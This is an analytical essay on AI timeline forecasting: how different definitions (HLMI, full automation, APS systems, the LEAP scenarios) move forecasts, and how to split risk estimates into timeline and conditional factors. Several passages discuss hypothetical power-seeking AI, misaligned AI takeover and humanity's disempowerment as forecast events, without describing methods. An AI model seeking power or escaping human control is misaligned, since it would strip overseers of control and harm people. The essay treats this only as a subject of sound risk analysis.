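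On the day the tournament closed, the median date on Metaculus was 2028 for the weaker of its two AGI questions and 2040 for the stronger one, so the harder list of tests added 12 years. The XPT's "advanced AI" lies between the two in difficulty, so Metaculus forecasters would presumably have given it a date between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' date of 2060 was at least 20 years later. The definitions can't explain that gap, which must come mostly from disagreement about AI progress.

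Some XPT participants discounted the Metaculus dates, arguing that the platform was too optimistic about technology or that its forecasters underestimated how hard it is for one system to do several unrelated things. Others thought it wise to defer to Metaculus because of its good record. One team noted that the Metaculus date for AGI had moved 15 years closer in a matter of months. If so, the news of 2022 moved the date more than the difference between the two lists of tests did.

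Participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, but only the superforecasters moved closer together. The standard deviation of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. For the date when Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the AI experts' roughly tripled. There were only five to nine AI experts, so one person changing their mind could have caused much of the increase.

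### The gap between tasks and occupations

Surveys of AI researchers contain an even larger gap, between two definitions that sound almost the same: HLMI, which covers every task, and the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Grace and colleagues report the dates by which researchers, taken together, gave each event a 50% chance:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
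|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The organisation that runs these surveys carried out another in 2024, and in 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* promised its results soon.

The definitions can't explain the gap, because as worded, full automation should arrive before HLMI or not long after. The two groups of respondents also don't differ much, because the organisers assigned the questions at random.

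Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in presentation. One is that only the people forecasting HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This is a real difference between the events, and it should make HLMI look more likely, but the effect would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. The combined forecast for full automation reaches only 20% in 2051, by which time the forecast for HLMI has passed 50%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, researchers would have to put the chance of a disruption that prevents full automation at 60% or more within about 25 years.

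The other difference looks more like a framing effect, in which people answer what is really the same question differently because of how it is presented. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. After that, "all occupations" probably brings to mind many jobs that are hard to automate. "Every task" is more abstract, and respondents may have pictured a very clever computer instead of a machine that can do each person's job.

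The format of the question also has a large effect. Half the respondents estimated the probability that a milestone would be reached within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. The rest gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For HLMI, the 50% date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. The definition, the survey and the population of researchers were the same, so the 17-year difference doesn't come from how advanced AI was defined.

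The gap between forecasts for tasks (HLMI) and occupations (full automation) still appears in both question formats. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers. Among people who estimated probabilities for fixed dates, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. Among those who estimated dates for fixed probabilities, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation.

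Another question in the 2023 survey lends some support to the earlier date. Researchers estimated how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area of AI had happened since they started working in it. At that rate, the median time left to reach human level was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years they gave for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. This is weak evidence because the question covered single areas of research, not all human work.

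Adamczewski recommends combining the HLMI and full automation answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that separate results let people choose the one they like, and he finds that the HLMI date has received far more publicity. Combining the answers makes sense if both questions describe the same event, but if they don't, 2073 isn't a forecast for either event. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement.

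The researchers also disagree widely, which a single date doesn't show. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the combined answers ran from 1% to 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, many respondents gave probabilities close to zero and many others close to 100%. The 2116 date falls between these two groups and matches the views of few people in either.

### A strict definition taken literally

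In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reach a very low estimate by applying every part of a demanding definition. They entered the paper in Open Philanthropy's contest, which defined AGI as AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. They stress that enormous progress in AI could fall far short of this threshold, and that even superhuman AI would not meet it if it were expensive to run.

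They break the event down into ten conditions and give each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AI equivalent to one human costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
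| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%, although no single condition looks hopeless. Six of the conditions, not counting the one about robots, have a probability of at least 60%.

The estimate is low mostly because of what has to happen after the software works. If the threshold did not require low running costs, robots, or the mass production of chips and electricity, the result would rise from 0.4% to about 9%. If the forecast also assumed that none of the five possible derailments would happen, it would rise to 24%. These figures are rough, because each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Governments might, for example, be less inclined to regulate AI that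 was too expensive to use widely. But all three totals are compatible with the same beliefs about algorithms and learning.

Multiplying many probabilities also compounds small errors in the same direction. If each of the first five probabilities were a quarter higher, so that 60% became 75% and 16% became 20%, the total would triple. Meeting one condition may also make others more likely. AI that learns faster than humans could help to design robots and chip factories, and the later probabilities need to be high enough to reflect this. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development disagree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in large part over whether their probabilities allow enough for this effect.

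### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026, using its definition based on non-physical work. The median expert's date was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates are conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Both groups put the chance of that at 80%.

An expert with these median views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), not 50%. Likewise, the conditional chance of 25% by 2039 becomes 20%, and 75% by 2065 becomes 60%. On a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065, AGI becomes more likely than not in about 2057, seven or eight years later than in the conditional forecast. This is approximate because it combines medians from two questions, but the shift comes entirely from removing the condition.

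The panel's answers can be compared with those of the XPT because both events depend on people affirming that AGI exists. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm this by 2050 and 75% by 2100. In 2026, the panel's superforecasters gave about a 40% chance of majority agreement that AGI exists by 2047 and 80% by 2100. The definitions and many of the people differ, but the comparison suggests that four years of rapid progress changed views about the next few decades much more than views about the whole century. The superforecasters' date was also slightly earlier than the experts' in 2026, whereas in the XPT it was much later.

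AI was advancing quickly while the panel was answering. For one question, the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR credited an Anthropic model with 3 hours and 6 minutes.

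The forecasters who volunteered for the AI Futures Project's 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, 17 years earlier than the AI researchers gave in 2023. Both surveys used the same abbreviation, but the 2025 definition covered only cognitive tasks and had no cost limit. The 2025 forecasters had also seen roughly another year of progress and had chosen to take part in a survey about AI's near future. All of these differences push towards an earlier date.

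The AI Futures Project's own forecasters separate their milestones more carefully. In April 2026, the project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, he gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would arrive before 2029. A company at that milestone would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

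On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. This assumption matters more than usual because the forecasters also call for such a slowdown.

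Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They infer that AI had made progress about 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. When they adjust their model to match this estimate, it gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. A simple extrapolation from researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The choice of method therefore moves the forecast date for the same milestone by well over a year.

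How much a change of definition moves a forecast also depends on how the forecaster expects AI to progress. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems to speed up AI research, so milestones follow one another quickly and a higher threshold for cognitive ability adds little time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect costs, factories and robots to slow progress, so each further requirement makes arrival by 2043 much less likely.

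## Do forecasters who see the same words answer the same question?

Forecasters who see the same definition may still forecast different events, because they can understand its words differently. Good Judgment, the company that chose the Future Fund's superforecasters, asked 21 superforecasters to review Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and give a probability for each of its premises. One of them, an AI specialist, gave two sets of forecasts for two meanings of "strategic awareness". In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) explains that he averaged the two sets because they were distorting the group's median.

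The reviewer's averaged timeline factor is 91.5%. Two probabilities with that average can be at most 17 points apart (83% and 100%), so the meaning of "strategic awareness" made fairly little difference to whether this reviewer expected APS systems by 2070. It may have mattered much more for the premise that such systems will be hard to align, where the average of 49% could come from two answers of 49% or from answers of 2% and 96%.

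Counting both sets separately would have changed the group's medians only slightly, raising the median timeline factor from 67.5% to 68.75% and lowering the median probability of high-impact failures from 30% to 27.5%. But the other 20 reviewers may also have differed over what "strategic awareness" means, without noticing that it could be read in more than one way. Their timeline factors ranged from 5% to 90%, and nobody knows how much of that range comes from different readings of the term.

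Carlsmith also had to interpret another reviewer's answers. In the data he received, this reviewer's probability was 0.01% on several questions. After reading the review, he replaced these figures with "No answer", "Less than .5%", "<.5% or 5%" and "Well below .5%".

### How reviewers read "APS"

Open Philanthropy had earlier collected a dozen other reviews of the report and published most of them with Carlsmith's replies. The standard questionnaire quoted his definition of APS systems, so its readers all saw the same words, but several reviewers found the definition unclear. Eli Lifland wanted to know more precisely what strategic awareness is, and the philosopher David Thorstad asked how much of the world that awareness has to cover.

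In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel proposed a simpler definition of an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Garfinkel thought this was roughly equivalent to the original, but Carlsmith saw two differences. The new definition includes a system that can work out how to gain power but pursues no objectives, which Carlsmith wants to exclude. It also excludes a system that would be powerful in today's world but arrives after everyone has improved their defences. Carlsmith wants to include that system because he measures "advanced" capabilities against the present.

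They also disagreed about what planning is. Garfinkel thinks a system plans when it improves its behaviour by simulating what would happen. He doubts that a feedforward network, which passes information once from input to output, can do this after training. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if it models the effects of its actions when deciding what to do, even if it would make the same decision next time. A feedforward network could therefore be an APS system by his standard. He concluded that they were using "different concepts of planning". Garfinkel later commented that they still hadn't understood each other's views.

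Garfinkel and Carlsmith also differed on when a group of models counts as one APS system, which could directly affect the timeline factor. Carlsmith's definition allows many smaller systems to count as one, but Garfinkel suggested a definition that would exclude a loose network of thousands of separate models. He pointed out that thousands of people and many pieces of software developed the International Space Station, and he expected AI that automated such work to have many parts too.

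Garfinkel gave a timeline factor of 30%, less than half of Carlsmith's 65%. Suppose he saw a 50% chance of APS systems in Carlsmith's sense, but thought that in two out of five of those futures they would all be loose networks. A narrower definition that excluded such networks would then give 30% (50% × 60%), and much of his disagreement with Carlsmith would be about the definition. But he may equally have used the definition as written and expected slower progress.

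Different readings can also affect the conditional factor. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argued that competition would keep a misaligned APS system in check, and that arguments to the contrary tend to assume a single AI far ahead of everyone else. Carlsmith replied that his main concern doesn't require such an AI, just as chimpanzees lost out to humans as a group without any single human taking over the world.

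Aschenbrenner also expected people to defend themselves with narrow AI, such as advanced cyber-defence systems. But Carlsmith pointed out that APS systems needn't be general, so a cyber-defence system could be one. Someone who imagines a single rogue APS system in a world of tools that people control will probably give a lower conditional factor than someone who imagines APS systems everywhere. Imagining the same world wouldn't have removed the whole disagreement, though, because Aschenbrenner also thought it would be fairly easy to make AI systems fight each other.

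The Good Judgment group's final median forecasts were 80% for APS systems by 2070 and 40% for AGI. Carlsmith notes that these are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but he leaves open whether the definitions justify so large a gap.

### Do Metaculus forecasters follow the criteria?

Metaculus publishes detailed resolution criteria for its AGI questions, but people disagree about how closely its forecasters follow them. In one online exchange, a reader asked the writer of a report how the criteria supported the report's claim that Metaculus forecasters expected AI better than humans at all relevant tasks in 2042. The writer agreed that the criteria didn't explicitly require this, but had thought that "AGI" implied it. The reader replied that this depends on whether forecasters answer the written criteria or the question's general "vibe", and that they probably give the criteria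 considerable weight.

If forecasters follow the criteria, 2042 is a forecast of when an AI system will pass a list of tests. Anyone who wants a date for AI that can do most jobs must then estimate the gap between the two events. If forecasters respond to the general idea of AGI instead, the date may be closer to what most readers want to know. But each forecaster then decides what counts as AGI, and the community's date combines forecasts of different events. If an AI passed the tests in 2030, forecasters who followed the criteria would be wrong about the date, but those who used their own idea of AGI might not be.

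Some evidence suggests that the criteria affect forecasts. Forecasters gave the stronger AGI question a date 12 years later than the weaker one, which would be unlikely if they had the same general idea in mind for both. However, the weaker question has "weakly general" in its title, so people who read only the titles might also have given it an earlier date.

Metaculus also scores its forecasters by the written criteria, which gives them a reason to read carefully. But Lifland, who helped to found the forecasting group Samotsvety, argues in *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* (Lifland, 2022) that Metaculus rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions. He guesses that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters have done as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. This is a reason to doubt how deeply they have thought about AI, but it is weaker evidence that they ignore the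 criteria, which take only minutes to read.

Still, some people skip short definitions. One reader of Lifland's post searched Carlsmith's report for "APS" and never read the list of properties that defines the term. Nobody can tell how many Metaculus forecasters do the same, so it is safest to quote their dates together with the tests.

### The LEAP scenarios

In its first LEAP surveys, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI capabilities by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher with occasional human guidance. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

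The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. In its report and public announcement, the institute presented these answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

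In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected, among other things, that the institute had dropped the words "best matching". A future can be closest to the rapid scenario without containing everything in it, so the chance that this scenario is the best match is higher than the chance that it happens in full. One of the report's authors quickly agreed to add the qualification.

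A few days later, Bouchard pointed out that the panellists had forecast a share of votes, not probabilities. Someone who predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote may well think his victory is almost certain.

The following example shows why the share doesn't determine the probability. Three forecasters all expect 23% of panellists, on average, to choose "rapid":

| Forecaster | Chance that progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
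|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| B | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

For forecaster B, the sum is 5% × 80% + 95% × 20% = 4% + 19% = 23%. B thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects a fifth of the panel to report it even if it doesn't happen. C thinks rapid progress is eight times as likely as B does, but expects half of the panel to miss it if it does happen. A's survey answer equals A's own probability because A trusts the panel to be unanimous and right. For other forecasters, the two can match only by coincidence.

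The pseudonymous writer titotal took up the objection and identified three different questions in the institute's report. The survey asked what share of panellists would choose a scenario. A footnote described this as the probability that panellists would choose it, which could mean the chance that it would be their most common choice. The main text gave the result as the probability of rapid progress. In titotal's example, a forecaster sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. That forecaster should see about a 36% chance that the panel chooses "rapid".

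The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scored answers by squared error, which rewards forecasters for giving the expected share. Under absolute error, forecaster A should have answered 0% instead of 23%, because A thinks it more likely than not that nobody will choose "rapid". Few people would work this out during a long survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what panellists had to forecast. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, later admitted that he had misread the question.

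By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately but doesn't show which question each panellist answered. Some may have misread it as Mathers did and given their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the average mixes those probabilities with forecasts of the vote.

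The institute defended its decision to ask about the panel by arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario has happened, but it can still count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts. Ezra Karger, who worked on the report, added that the question is useful even for a panellist who will choose "rapid" whatever happens, because he can still forecast what his peers will say. titotal accepted that questions need scoring but replied that a single question can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel.

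Karger also argued that the error didn't greatly affect the report's results, since several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. That is a fair defence of the report, but it doesn't justify quoting the 23% alone. People might easily do that, because few of the survey's 18 questions covered AI progress in general.

### Disagreement about the slow scenario

Bouchard also thought the slow scenario, the slowest option panellists could choose, included too much progress. At the time, Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, though their criteria included details that the scenario lacks. By presenting so much progress as "slow", the survey might have led panellists to expect more than they otherwise would.

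The report's author replied that panellists could understand "best matching" to include futures with less progress than the slow scenario, or more than the rapid one. The question wasn't meant to measure the chances of those extremes, and other LEAP questions covered a wider range. The author also argued that adding scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. These are reasonable arguments for having only three scenarios, but they don't show that the choice of baseline had no effect. Testing that would require giving some panellists a different baseline.

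People also disagreed about how much progress the slow scenario describes. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching its capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. The report's author had heard from people who thought AI already had them. The scenario lists many abilities, from writing short stories to making coffee, but doesn't specify how many of them AI must have. Someone who requires all of them will think AI is far from the scenario, while someone who goes by overall impression may think AI has already reached it. The same problem can affect any risk forecast conditional on a scenario like this one.

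### Pooling different readings

Combining forecasts makes it harder to notice that forecasters interpreted the question differently, because the combined result has a single label. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how 15 AGI forecasts changed between 2023 and April 2026. The forecasts come from researchers such as Ajeya Cotra and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself.

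Under the common definition, most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans. FutureSearch admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the researchers, but doesn't name them. The definition also fits Metaculus's AGI questions awkwardly, because they have no cost requirement and the stronger one includes a robotics test.

Even the tracker's own wording varies. Its title refers to automating all cognitive labour, its definition refers to most of it being automatable, and its chart caption refers to most of it being fully automated. A forecaster might expect AI to be able to do most office work by 2030, companies to have automated most of it by 2036, and all of it to be automated by 2045. Any of these dates could appear on the chart under the same label.

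The tracker is more useful for seeing how each person's forecast changes than for comparing people. Everyone who updated their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. If each person kept their own definition, that is good evidence that they had come to expect faster progress. A gap between two people's dates is much weaker evidence that they disagree, since they may be using different thresholds. The trend is also unreliable if people change their definitions between forecasts. A researcher who gave 2032 for AI that does most remote work, and a year later gave 2035 for AI that does all of it, would seem to have become more sceptical even if their views had not changed.

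### Signs of a different reading

Numbers alone seldom show how a forecaster has read a question. Lifland published the forecasts of 11 Samotsvety members without their reasons. Their probabilities of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 ran from 3% to 91.5%, although the group had discussed Carlsmith's report section by section. Different readings may account for some of that range, but outsiders can't tell how much. A written rationale makes it easier to check, and several things in it suggest that the forecaster has a different threshold in mind:

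- The forecaster restates the definition and changes it, as Garfinkel did with APS systems.
- The reasons concern something the definition doesn't require. If the question is when AI could do a job, then customers' distrust and slow adoption are reasons for a late date only if the forecaster is answering a different question.
- The reasons leave out a difficult requirement. A forecast of HLMI that discusses only language models, and never robots, is probably a forecast of AI that does cognitive work.
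- The forecaster gives two answers, like the reviewer with two meanings of "strategic awareness".
- The forecaster thinks AI has already reached a threshold that others consider remote.
- The answer makes little sense for the question as written. One of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers gave far less than a 0.1% chance that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, while other reviewers gave between 50% and 98%. The reviewer had probably estimated the chance that all of this would happen.

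A forecaster may also understand the criteria but doubt that meeting them would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses forecasts about a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasting accuracy with that of superforecasters in 2024. Many forecasters noted that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, but struggles with geopolitics. Others warned that the benchmark favours AI because many of its questions are data-heavy, the human score stays fixed and AI systems get several attempts.

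Someone who gives an early date for those reasons is answering the question as written, even if they doubt that AI will really forecast better than people. But if someone gives a late date because AI is poor at geopolitics, without considering how much of the benchmark concerns geopolitics, they may be predicting when AI will be better than people at forecasting in general.

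## What errors follow when the two factors name different events?

When a timeline forecast and a risk forecast refer to different events, multiplying them gives the wrong risk. Comparing two people's forecasts can also mislead, even if each person's numbers are consistent, because the choice of event affects how much of their disagreement seems to be about timelines. An invented example with two forecasters, Ann and Ben, shows both errors.

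Let A be the arrival by 2070 of AI that can do all remote work, and B the arrival by 2070 of AI that is better than humans at everything. If B happens, A does too. Assume for now that an AI catastrophe by 2070 (C) can happen only if B does.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A arrives | 90% | 95% |
| B arrives | 30% | 80% |
| Catastrophe, given B | 10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe, given A | 3.3% | 21.1% |
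| Total risk | 3% | 20% |

The fourth row follows from the others. Of 1,000 equally likely futures, Ann expects 900 to contain A, 300 of those 900 to contain B as well, and 30 of those 300 to end in catastrophe. Her probability of catastrophe given A is therefore 30 in 900, or 3.3%.

### The wrong product

Suppose Ann answers two surveys that define "AGI" differently. In the first, where it means A, she gives AGI a 90% chance. In the second, where it means B, she gives a 10% chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe. A reader who multiplies the two answers gets 9%, but Ann's real estimate is 3%, because she gives B only a 30% chance. A reader who makes the opposite mistake multiplies that 30% by the 3.3% chance she gives to a catastrophe if A happens, and gets 1%, a third of her real estimate.

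The size of the error is easy to derive. Since catastrophe happens only within B, and B lies within A, P(C given A) = P(C) ÷ P(A) and P(C given B) = P(C) ÷ P(B). It follows that

P(A) × P(C given B) = P(C) × P(A)/P(B)

P(B) × P(C given A) = P(C) × P(B)/P(A).

When the two factors name different events, their product is the true risk multiplied by the ratio of the two timeline factors, or by the inverse of that ratio. Ann thinks A is three times as likely as B, so her estimate is either three times the true risk or a third of it.

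The risk can also be calculated by multiplying three probabilities: that A arrives, that B arrives given A, and that catastrophe happens given B. For Ann, that is 90% × 33% × 10% = 3%. Multiplying 90% by 10% leaves out the second probability, while multiplying 30% by 3.3% counts it twice, because both numbers already include it.

The same mistake distorts Ben's estimate much less, because he thinks B will probably follow A. His 20% becomes 23.8% or 16.8%. The error therefore also changes the apparent gap between the two forecasters. Ben's estimate is 6.7 times Ann's, but the wrong products make it look 2.6 times as high in one case and 17 times as high in the other.

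A wrong product can be hard to notice because it is still a number between 0% and 100%. Occasionally the error is obvious. If Ann put the chance of catastrophe given B at 50%, multiplying by her 90% for A would give a risk of 45%, which is higher than the 30% chance she gives that the AI needed for a catastrophe will arrive.

Sometimes neither event implies the other, as with HLMI and APS systems. For any two events T and U, P(T) × P(C given U) equals P(C and U) × P(T)/P(U). So the direction of the error depends on which event the forecaster thinks is more likely, and forecasters may disagree about that.

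Different dates can cause the same problem, because AI that arrives by 2040 has also arrived by 2100. Someone might think early arrival is especially dangerous because it leaves little time to prepare. If they multiply their timeline factor for 2100 by a conditional factor that assumes arrival by 2040, they apply the danger of early arrival to AI that arrives in the 2090s too.

### Attributing the gap

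Suppose now that nobody mixes up the events, and a reader wants to know why Ben's risk is 6.7 times Ann's. If T is B, his timeline factor is 2.67 times hers (80% against 30%) and his conditional factor is 2.5 times hers (25% against 10%). Multiplying 2.67 by 2.5 gives 6.7, so the two factors contribute about equally to the difference.

Logarithms make this exact, because they turn multiplication into addition. The attribution share of timelines is

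log(Ben's timeline factor ÷ Ann's timeline factor) ÷ log(Ben's risk ÷ Ann's risk).

The conditional factor's share is calculated the same way, and the two shares add up to 100%. With B as the threshold, timelines account for log 2.67 ÷ log 6.67, or 52%, of the gap. With A as the threshold, Ben's timeline factor is 1.06 times Ann's, so timelines account for 3% of the gap.

Neither forecaster has changed any belief. A reader who sees only the figures for A will conclude that Ann and Ben agree about timelines and disagree about the danger. The figures for B suggest that timelines explain half of the disagreement. Both descriptions are correct for their own threshold, and the three steps show why they differ:

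| Step | Ann | Ben | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A arrives | 90% | 95% | 3% |
| B arrives, given A | 33% | 84% | 49% |
| Catastrophe, given B | 10% | 25% | 48% |

Almost half of the gap comes from the middle step, whether AI that can do all remote work will lead to AI that is better at everything by 2070. This disagreement belongs to the timeline factor if T is B, but if T is A, it is hidden in the conditional factor, where it looks like a disagreement about danger. Showing Ann evidence about robots might address it, but showing her research on how to control advanced AI would not.

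More generally, as long as catastrophe requires the highest threshold under consideration, raising the threshold lowers the timeline factor and raises the conditional factor, while their product stays the same. The product is always P(C), so if one factor falls the other must rise in proportion. (If a forecaster is certain that the higher threshold will follow the lower one, both factors stay as they were.)

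The share of the gap attributed to timelines can therefore change greatly with the choice of T. If T were AI that can play chess, which already exists, both timeline factors would be 100% and timelines would explain none of the gap. If T were AI that actually causes a catastrophe, both conditional factors would be 100% and timelines would explain all of it. Raising the threshold increases the share attributed to timelines only if the more worried person is also more confident that the higher threshold will follow the lower one, as Ben is.

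The same calculation can explain why one person's risk estimate has changed over time. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts of HLMI, full automation and transformative AI have all moved earlier, but by very different amounts. A forecaster whose risk estimate has doubled could attribute much or little of the change to timelines, again depending on which event they use.

Economists use a similar method to explain changes in energy use. In *What Drives Energy Use?*, Benatia, Molinié and Pineau (2026) treat energy use per person in each sector as the product of activity, the energy needed per unit of activity and, for buildings, the climate. They use logarithms to split the 12.8% fall in US energy use per person between 2006 and 2022 into contributions that add up to the whole fall. Lower energy needs per unit of activity account for about 16 percentage points. This is more than the whole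 fall because other changes, such as larger commercial buildings, pushed energy use up.

Attribution shares can exceed 100% in the same way. Suppose a third forecaster, Cara, gives B a 15% chance and catastrophe given B a 60% chance, so her total risk is 9%. That is three times Ann's, even though Cara thinks B is half as likely. Timelines account for −63% of the gap and the conditional factor for 163%. If two forecasters' total risks are equal, there is no gap to divide, even if they hold opposite views about timelines and danger.

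Benatia and colleagues also warn that an exact decomposition supports little interpretation. It can attribute a fall in energy use to lower needs per unit of activity without showing why those needs fell. Likewise, an attribution share can show which factor a disagreement falls under, but not what the two people disagree about.

### A check in percentage points

Using logarithms is a choice, and some readers will find it more natural to divide up the 17 percentage points between 3% and 20%. To do this, start with Ann's two factors and replace them with Ben's one at a time. The result depends on which factor changes first:

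| Order, with B as the threshold | Due to timelines | Due to the conditional factor |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline factor first | 5 points (3% to 8%) | 12 points (8% to 20%) |
| Conditional factor first | 12.5 points (7.5% to 20%) | 4.5 points (3% to 7.5%) |

Timelines account for 29% of the gap in the first row and 74% in the second. The shares differ because raising the timeline factor adds more risk when the AI is more dangerous. Raising the chance of B from 30% to 80% adds 5 percentage points to the risk at Ann's conditional factor of 10%, but 12.5 points at Ben's 25%.

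Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends reporting the joint effect separately. In this example, 5 points would be due to timelines alone, 4.5 to the conditional factor alone, and 7.5 to the combination. She compares the joint effect to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so crediting all the pleasure to whichever went in last would be arbitrary. In her data on marriages, the choice of decomposition scheme matters a great deal for Romania but hardly at all for the United States.

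Another solution is to average over all possible orders, a method called the Shapley decomposition. According to *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), a study of the growth of services in 76 economies, this is the only attribution that treats the components symmetrically, doesn't depend on their order and adds up exactly to the total change. With more components, the order can matter even more. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) divides the growth in electric cars' market share among six causes, which can change in 720 different orders, and finds that a cause's importance can vary greatly with the order.

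Ann and Ben have only two factors, so there are two orders to average. Timelines then explain 8.75 of the 17 points, or 51%, close to the 52% from logarithms. Logarithms have the small advantage that splitting a factor into steps never changes its total share. With the Shapley method, splitting the arrival of B into two steps raises its total from 8.75 points to 8.81.

Averaging removes the dependence on order but not on the threshold. With A as the threshold, timelines explain 0.17 to 1.05 points of the gap (1–6%), depending on the order. With B, they explain 29–74%. These ranges don't overlap, so the threshold matters here whichever method the reader uses.

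### Catastrophe below the threshold

So far, catastrophe could happen only in futures with B. Suppose Ann now decides that AI limited to remote work is dangerous too, and gives a 5% chance of catastrophe in futures with A but not B. Her 1,000 futures include 600 of these, so she expects 30 catastrophes in them, in addition to the 30 she already expected in futures with B, and her total risk rises to 6%.

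If T is A, Ann's timeline factor is 90%, her conditional factor is 6.7%, and their product is the full 6%. If T is B, the product is still only 30% × 10% = 3%, and the other 3% is residual risk. Raising the threshold from A to B now halves the product, so anyone who reports the product for B as Ann's total estimate leaves out half of the risk.

Residual risk also limits how much doubts about timelines can lower the total. Suppose Ann halves her probability of B to 15% but still gives A 90%. Without residual risk, her estimate would halve too. But the 15 percentage points she takes from B move to futures with A but not B, where she puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Her new total is 15% × 10% + 75% × 5% = 5.25%, only an eighth lower than before.

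Raising the threshold can raise or lower the conditional factor. Ann's 6.7% for catastrophe given A is an average of the 10% risk in futures with B and the 5% risk in futures with A alone, weighted by how likely each is. Raising the threshold to B excludes the safer futures, so the conditional factor rises to 10%. It would fall if she thought futures with A alone were more dangerous than those with B, perhaps because she expected B to arrive only in a world that had already learned to manage weaker AI.

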